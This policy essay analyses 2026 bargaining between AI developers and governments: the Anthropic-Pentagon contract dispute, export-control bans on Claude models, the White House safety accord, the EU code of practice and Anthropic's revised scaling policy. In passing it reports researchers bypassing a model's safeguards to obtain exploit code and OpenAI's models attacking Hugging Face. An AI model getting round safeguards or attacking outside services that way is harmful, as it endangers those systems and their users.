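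There is also the practical argument that a commander who is unsure whether a mission counts as autonomous warfare may have no time to ask. Michael cited the suggested phone calls as evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but thinks an essential tool becomes unreliable if its supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

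In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that the military makes military decisions. He objected to surveillance because he thought the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital to national defence, but he objected to them now because he considered current AI too unreliable to choose and attack targets without people. He said he had offered to help make it more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

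The two sides seem to have meant different things by "surveillance". When officials called mass surveillance illegal, they were probably not counting the purchase of commercial records, which is often legal. "All lawful uses" would therefore have allowed what Anthropic feared most. If the Pentagon had no plans to analyse such records, a written ban would have had little practical effect on it, though other suppliers might have asked for bans of their own.

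Anthropic's position also had a weakness. Once Claude was running on military systems, the company could neither shut it down nor see what users asked it, so it relied on the Pentagon to honor the written limits.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal for classified work on the day of the deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the day before that OpenAI would push for the same limits as Anthropic, according to an Axios report relayed by Fortune (2026). The Decoder reports that he negotiated the agreement within a day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the main clauses, including some that the parties added on March 2.

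| | Anthropic's existing terms | Pentagon's demand | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broad, with exceptions | All lawful uses | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No separate limit | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No separate limit | AI may not independently direct weapons where law or policy requires human control |
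| Developer's means of checking | None once the model is running | Not part of the demand | Runs its own safety filters in the cloud, with security-cleared staff involved |

OpenAI's weapons clause forbids less than Anthropic's because it applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if they change later. The published text gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons, but not for the laws and policies that determine when human control is required.

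OpenAI got more on enforcement, however. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, so it can operate its own filters. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in his leaked memo, though he later apologized for the memo's tone.

The March addition to OpenAI's contract bars deliberate surveillance of Americans with commercially acquired data, which looks very close to what Anthropic had wanted three days earlier. The Pentagon may have found this limit easier to accept in a contract for "all lawful purposes" with a company that had not fought it in public. Or qualifications such as "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" may have made the clause weaker than Anthropic's version. OpenAI's full contract and Anthropic's last draft would help settle this, but both are still secret. OpenAI says that the NSA would need a separate agreement to use its services,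 and that it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

### Who was in a hurry?

Neither side lost much while they negotiated, because the Pentagon kept using Claude and Anthropic kept earning money under the old terms. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, describes Anthropic as happy either to continue under the existing contract or to end it. The contract was also small for Anthropic, worth at most an average of $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Circlo, a news digest, gives for the company early in the dispute.

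The Pentagon chose the deadline itself, and Michael's email of March 4 shows that a deal was still possible afterward, so the date alone put little pressure on Anthropic. The threatened penalty was much more serious. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If Anthropic had seen even a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion, its expected loss would have been $200 million, as much as the whole contract could pay. A company that cared only about money would have had good reason to sign, unless it expected signing to cost it even more or was confident that a judge would intervene, as Judge Lin did within a month.

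A threat also works only if giving in would avert it. During the lawsuit, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that accepting the terms alone would not have spared Anthropic the measures. Anthropic could not have known this in February, but it had other reasons to doubt the threats. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.

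If the reports about the final day are accurate, the Pentagon made most of the late concessions, so the deadline seems to have hurried the Pentagon, which had set it. The Pentagon may have wanted Claude more than it admitted. American forces were in major combat operations by early March, and Michael told Amodei in the March 4 email that he was running out of time. But the evidence for these concessions comes from Amodei and anonymous sources, and Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon's position had never wavered.

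The alternating-offer model also treats the government as one bargainer. Lin concluded that Michael was negotiating with apparent optimism while Trump and Hegseth were preparing to punish Anthropic publicly. Anthropic could have satisfied Michael and still been punished.

### Other suppliers

Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. OpenAI, Google and xAI had military contracts, but Claude was already deeply integrated into the Pentagon's classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake. By September 10, more than six months after the deadline, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. In February, then, the Pentagon's alternative to a deal was to replace Claude, which would be slow and uncertain.

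OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon made Anthropic easier to replace, though Altman presented it as an attempt to calm the dispute. A capable supplier that accepted "all lawful purposes" may well have been worth more to the Pentagon than further talks with Anthropic. In an open letter, employees of OpenAI and Google had accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in.

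Anthropic also gave up some leverage by not threatening to withdraw Claude immediately. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and after the designation it promised to provide its models at nominal cost for as long as the transition took. These offers made it much easier for the Pentagon to leave. But a threat to cut off the military during a war would have been strong evidence for the claim that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier.

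The two sides still had something to gain from each other after the break. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, and news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

### Were the limits real red lines?

Anthropic refused trades that a party with ordinary preferences would probably have accepted. It turned down softer wording, then a deal that Amodei said gave it everything except one phrase, and it suffered a heavy penalty as a result. Yet it was willing to change other safety commitments. It had already dropped most of its restrictions on military use, and CBS News noted that it narrowed its general safety pledge during the dispute.

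The parties could quite easily have split the limits into smaller concessions. Amodei tied the weapons limit to the reliability of current AI, so they could have agreed to lift it once Claude passed certain tests. The suggested phone calls would have allowed exceptions case by case. On surveillance, the negotiators had already begun to treat foreign intelligence data and commercial data separately. According to PPC Land, Amodei also claimed in a CBS interview that the two limits left 98 to 99 percent of the military's uses unaffected. If his estimate is even roughly right, the talks failed over a small part of a valuable deal.

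It was harder to compromise on who would decide. Hegseth objected to any supplier having "veto power", and requiring the Pentagon to phone Anthropic for permission would have given the company that power. His January order also made an exception for Anthropic awkward, since every other AI supplier could have asked for the same. Amodei had published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both men had therefore publicly committed themselves before they met, much like Schelling's two bargainers who post incompatible final offers.

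OpenAI's agreement offered a way out of this, because it opened with the Pentagon's phrase and then added limits. Schelling recommends this sort of redefinition. Anthropic rejected the redefinitions it was shown because of what they would have allowed, which suggests that it cared about substance and not only appearances.

### What a reputation was worth

Anthropic could have lost some of its staff if it had conceded. O'Brien and Toropin point out that the company attracts talented people by promising to build AI responsibly, and that it risked losing their trust. The open letter from employees of its rivals shows that such people were following the dispute. Nobody has measured how many would have left, but a company that competes for scarce researchers could reasonably give up a $200 million contract to keep them.

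The effect on customers is less clear. Circlo reports that Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store during the dispute and that Anthropic's annualized revenue climbed from $14 billion to $19 billion. The company was already growing very fast, so the dispute may have had little to do with the increase. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its US Food and Drug Administration work.

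Foreign governments were also watching. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* suggests that the dispute could remind international customers how much power Washington has over American technology companies. The effects are a matter of guesswork, but customers might become wary of all American suppliers, even Anthropic, which resisted. They might also take Anthropic's promises more seriously after seeing what it would risk to keep them.

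The Pentagon had its own reputation to consider. Punishing Anthropic meant losing a model that military users had praised. That makes little sense in a single negotiation, but more if the Pentagon expected to negotiate with other developers and wanted to discourage them from refusing. Lin similarly saw the public announcements as an effort to make an example of the company.

### The designation in court

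Hegseth had used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products could expose its systems to sabotage. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a separate court. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether the two limits were reasonable.

In California, Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, denied the company a chance to respond, and gone beyond what the law allowed. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

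Lin also noticed that Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract. Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. When the same official negotiates a contract and assesses the risk, outsiders cannot easily tell a security finding from a bargaining threat.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second law, sided with the government and in April refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military supply decisions during a war. The court upheld the designation in its final ruling on September 25, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The vote was two to one, and the majority found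 "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two judges who later formed the majority stressed at the May hearing how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern could apply to any advanced model whose developer had lost the Pentagon's trust.

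Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts that contractors provide, but Lin's order protects the rest of Anthropic's business. This roughly separates a customer's ordinary right to go elsewhere from the much broader punishment that Hegseth threatened in February.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If the ruling stands, the next developer to face such a threat will have more reason to believe it, and one that earns more of its income from the military may not be able to hold out. Morse wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed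 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

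## What happens when a government can impose terms if talks fail?

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but a court limited how much further it could go. A government that regulates AI has harsher options than switching suppliers. It can take a model off the market while talks continue, or ask lawmakers to impose the terms it wanted. Either power changes what each side would be left with if talks failed, so it can change the deal even if the government never uses it.

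### Threatening a law and banning sales

A government that can legislate if talks fail has an outside option. In the testing example, the power to impose rules it valued at 20 days of testing would not help the patient government, because it already gets more than that by negotiating. But if the government lost 10 percent a week, like the developer, it would get only 14.2 days when the developer proposed first, and the threat of imposing those rules would raise this to 20.

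But passing a law takes time and can fail. If the hurried government thought its bill had only an even chance of passing, and it would get nothing if the bill failed, the threat would be worth about 10 days to it. That is less than the government gets by talking, so the developer could ignore the threat.

A ban that takes effect at once instead lowers the developer's disagreement payoff. Suppose the developer can sell its model during the talks, and an endless stalemate would be worth as much to it as avoiding 12 days of testing. The two sides then bargain over the other 18 days, and with very short rounds the test lasts 15.1 days. If the government bans sales until they agree, the developer gets nothing from a stalemate and the test lasts 25.2 days. The test is longer because the developer has no income while it waits, since both discount factors are unchanged.

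At least once in 2026, the US government imposed a ban and then negotiated. The European Union also passed its law before negotiating the details.

### A request for early access

The American talks began after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and officials saw how well it could find and exploit software flaws. The White House considered reviewing such models before release. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require these reviews and should set up voluntary ones through existing agencies.

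A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days of early access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to a lobbying firm's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026). President Trump was due to sign on May 21 but postponed, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and technology executives had called him. The order Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days, so the government gave up 60 of the 76 days between the two positions.

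The companies had little reason to hurry, because without an order they could release models as before. Officials had more reason to hurry, since another model like Mythos could appear at any time. This fits the bargaining model, but Trump may have just agreed with the people who called him.

The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is narrower than summaries suggest. The 30-day review period comes before a developer shares a model with other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part, and it rules out any reading that would create compulsory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government,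 so a developer could not rely on it in court if a review lasted 40 days.

An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the order's main flaw is that it is voluntary, so it cannot bind an unwilling developer.

### Two models withdrawn

Ten days later, the government used a different law to force Anthropic to restrict access to two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group working on cyber defence. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

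Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the ban to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the report gave little reason to single out Fable, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

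Anthropic was under heavy time pressure because it could not sell its newest models while rivals kept selling theirs. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also wrongly flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for government research. Anthropic says these promises combine existing practice with new offers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the package resulted from the ban.

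The government also had something to lose by waiting. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure operators, but its letter did not mention Fable (Fortune, 2026). Mythos had the weaker safeguards, so the government cannot have based its decision on safeguards alone. It may have started with the model that American defenders needed most. It may also have thought that a few vetted users posed less danger than the public.

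The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a "fragile truce". Wilful violations of US export controls can lead to prison, so Anthropic could hardly have ignored the ban. The promises it made to end the ban have no stated penalty, but the department could presumably impose new controls if Anthropic broke them.

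The government could also act quickly. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to. A threat is much easier to believe when one department can carry it out in a day than when it requires passing a bill.

The Trump administration may have had a motive for the action besides security. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that another administration might have done the same, but points out that this one was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon contract.

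### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June, but two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. This was the first time the US government had made such a request of an American AI company before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave the model to only about 20 partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected such tight limits. That article mentions government approval of each customer, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating.

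OpenAI wanted to launch immediately, and neither it nor the government cited a law that required it to wait. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step towards a broad release and objected to making such a process permanent. The government approved a broad launch by July 8, so the concession delayed OpenAI by less than two weeks.

The government's request had no stated penalty, but Fable was still off the market when OpenAI agreed to the delay. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. If so, the government got a concession from a second company without threatening it. Fable's absence may also have made the delay easier to accept, because for those few days OpenAI had one fewer competitor for customers who wanted the strongest model.

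The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, had reached a similar view. *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as having created an involuntary licensing system in practice. An article in Lawfare puts more weight on the government's spending. Agencies can make cooperation a condition of doing business with them, which doesn't require a licensing statute.

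### Rules that outsiders cannot read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design a framework with the industry. In early July they were discussing benchmarks and timetables for new models, and who could use them in the United States and abroad. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that an announcement might come within a week, but it took another month. The White House then said it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose what it had agreed to, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

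The 60-day limit put pressure mainly on the officials, who answered to the president for meeting it. They seem to have met it by leaving difficult questions open. People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A month later, sources for another Axios *Scoop* (2026) still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model.

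The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This exempts the Chinese developers who publish most of the strongest open models, though a voluntary arrangement with Washington would have had little influence on them anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

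Chinese competition gives the government a reason to avoid delay as well. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* puts China's leading models roughly six to ten months behind America's. A 30-day review that delayed a release by the full 30 days would use up a tenth to a sixth of that lead. A government that worries about the lead should therefore be willing to settle for a shorter review, even if it considers the models dangerous.

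Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) describes keeping the framework's details to participating companies. This can protect classified tests, but it also gives officials an advantage in bargaining, because a developer that cannot see what its rivals agreed to has trouble arguing that it deserves the same terms. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers objected. Outsiders cannot tell what the companies conceded or whether the framework contains any penalty. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

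### An accord with no penalty

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI publicly signed the next agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking by the models, hire independent auditors, and have a board committee review the results.

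In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no mechanism for enforcing the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

The companies were under pressure to show the public something. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and several of the chief executives at the meeting had called for slower development. The White House was under similar pressure five weeks before an election, because it opposed federal AI legislation and needed an alternative. Neither side gave up much, since the accord originally had no dates.

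Deadlines were added on December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract before any auditing has begun.

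Dates make a promise easier to check. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which called the accord nonbinding but thought the meeting added weight to it. If a company has no auditor on January 1, journalists and legislators can say so. That may embarrass a company that depends on public trust, but it would matter less to others.

### Did the companies sign to head off Congress?

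Companies sometimes regulate themselves in the hope that lawmakers will leave them alone, and the timing of the accord makes that motive plausible here. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and the companies agreed to the December dates a month later. The first deadlines fall just before the new Congress meets, so executives called to testify will be able to point to auditors they have already hired.

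The accord was also cheap. Suppose a strict law would cost a company 100 and the accord costs it 2. Signing is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the law by more than two percentage points. A company could therefore sign even if it doubted that the accord would influence Congress.

But the accord was a deal with the president, who cannot promise that Congress won't legislate. He can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. Since Trump already opposed such legislation, the companies had less need to bargain for protection from it while he was in office. They might still have wanted to influence what happens after he leaves.

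The signers also disagree about regulation. In June Anthropic asked for the rules on model releases to be "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to all leading developers. A careful company can gain from a law that binds its rivals, as in Laufer and colleagues' model of safety minimums. If Anthropic meant what it wrote, it did not sign to prevent legislation, although it might have hoped to influence a law's contents. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, which would have made signing a poor way to avoid rules altogether. Still, the companies might have preferred milder rules, based on their own promises, to whatever Congress wrote.

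There were other reasons to sign. The president who invited the six companies led a government that had recently taken one company's best models off the market, and a refusal would have been conspicuous. Another Just Security article, about the June order, argues that companies usually accept voluntary rules out of self-interest and that this order could empower both the industry and the White House. Fear of Congress was probably one motive for some signers, but the public evidence for it is mostly timing.

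### Europe's code of practice

European companies and officials negotiated after the law was in place. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, with legal duties for developers of general-purpose models due to start on August 2, 2025. All these developers had to document their models and comply with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models also had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

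The Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code can use it to show they are meeting their duties, while those that refuse have the same duties and must show this another way. If nobody had produced an adequate code in time, the European Commission could have written common rules itself. Developers therefore could not have escaped regulation by refusing to agree, though they might have in Washington.

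Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Act called for a finished code by May 2, 2025, but it did not appear until July 10. In early July, more than 40 European executives, including the head of the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, but the Commission refused and the date for the legal duties did not change. Developers had about three weeks to read the final text before the duties began.

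Some terms became weaker during the talks. Earlier drafts required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The March draft made this assessment optional, which angered civil rights groups. The final code names four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The final copyright chapter also dropped a commitment that developers make reasonable efforts to check how third parties had collected the data they supplied.

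The code still requires independent outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter if there are too few evaluators, because a developer in a hurry would have little reason to search harder than the code requires.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's use of AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially on copyright. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

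Mistral's decision fits the theory. It first tried to postpone the law, which would have left it better off without a deal. When that failed, it signed. The law does not explain everything, though, because Meta faced the same duties on the same date and chose to prove its compliance separately.

The Commission promised to be patient in the first year and work with signers that had not yet carried out every commitment. Its power to enforce the Act's duties began on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to learn how readily it will use them.

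### Specific promises and enforceable ones

The European terms are more specific than the published American ones, and the law gives them more force:

| | United States, 2026 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | Closed models that officials judge state-of-the-art and a security risk | A legal test, with a presumption based on the computing power used in training |
| Outside checks | Up to 30 days of government access, and an auditor with no date to finish | Independent evaluation before release, with exceptions |
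| Reporting serious incidents | No public standard | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Penalty for breaking a promise | None announced | Fines for breaching the legal duties behind the code |
| Power to stop a model | Export controls, imposed in a day | Commission can restrict or recall a model under the Act |

The code is still voluntary, so a developer that breaks one of its terms has not necessarily broken the law, but it would have to show the Commission that it had met the underlying duty some other way. Even so, Europe and the United States differ greatly on incident reporting. A signer of the European code must report within two days if its model helped cause a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. In September, according to Axios, American developers had no formal reporting process of their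 own.

Although European enforcement is better on paper, developers may not fear Brussels more than Washington. The US government removed Fable from the market three days after its release, without a public rule that Anthropic could have checked beforehand. That gives developers a strong reason to cooperate but little idea of what cooperation requires, so they may concede whatever officials seem to want, including things that do little for safety. A company can prepare for the European duties years ahead, but it can also estimate what a breach would cost and decide that the fine is worth paying.

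Meta refused the European code but signed the White House accord 14 months later. It had publicly objected to the code's legal uncertainty, yet the accord's terms are much vaguer. The obvious difference is that companies face no fines for breaking the accord.

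## Can rival developers bargain their way to a slowdown?

Unlike a government that asks an AI developer for safety commitments, a rival developer has its own models to sell. If one company slows down, its competitors can use the time to win its customers or take the lead, even if they give nothing in return. Models of AI races suggest that developers could sometimes all gain by slowing down together. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly supported the idea, and two companies paused some of their work, but the companies did not agree on a joint limit to their speed.

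### How Anthropic tied its promises to its rivals

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of ability before it had the safeguards to match. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onward, it could also do so if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards.

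On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons as a plan of its own. Security that could stop a powerful state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

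| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
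| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic kept the appendix when it revised the policy again in July.

The promises to delay apply if Anthropic is far ahead or if all its serious competitors are careful. Neither applies in a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. It may also be hard to get strong evidence about every competitor. If there were four, and Anthropic had an independent 80 percent chance of getting the evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all four would be only 41 percent. Even if every developer promised to match careful competitors, none would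 have to go first, so they could keep the promise whether they were all careful or all careless.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards. The policy adds that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, citing TIME, reports that an Anthropic executive thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments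 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, thought the old policy had also distorted Anthropic's judgment. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could have forced a pause. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

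Karnofsky also rejects the idea that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity, not a warning. That could happen in a prisoner's dilemma too, so it matters more whether these companies would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. If they would not, there is no surplus to share with them, and a pact would have to offer them something else.

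### What the broken promise cost

Many people had thought Anthropic's old policy was binding. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the policy had always depended on governments turning such promises into regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

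In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose whether to pause. But he thought people had relied on the broken promises, and that breaking them made it harder for developers and governments to trust each other in future. He also feared that a safety-minded company endorsing "race logic" would leave others less willing to make sacrifices.

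Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change, partly because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They came to prefer honesty to a promise that the company would not have kept. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have used the exception for careless competitors to avoid pausing, and would then have had a reason to play down its own contribution to the risk. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would weaken their policies without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced with the change.

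In Schelling's terms, the old promise was a weak commitment because Anthropic could undo it. By changing it, Anthropic damaged the reputation it would need in talks with rivals. But a promise that openly depends on what others do may be easier to believe, because Anthropic has less reason to break a promise that never requires it to pause while every competitor keeps going.

### From one company's offer to public support

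In June 2026 Anthropic came closer to making an offer in its essay *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned about AI that could design its own successors without human help. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It did not propose a length or a starting date, and it admitted that a credible pause would need rules for when to start, when to stop and who decides. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier. The timing could make rivals suspicious, though it doesn't show that the offer was insincere.

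In late July, employees of several leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They described companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (letter reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

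OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, it placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future." Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Rivals can agree more easily to develop tools for slowing down than to use them, because developing the tools doesn't require anyone to give up a lead.

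On September 3, five sponsors of state AI safety laws called on developers to immediately establish a jointly negotiated slowdown framework that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They thought AI was probably advancing too fast for governments to act in time.

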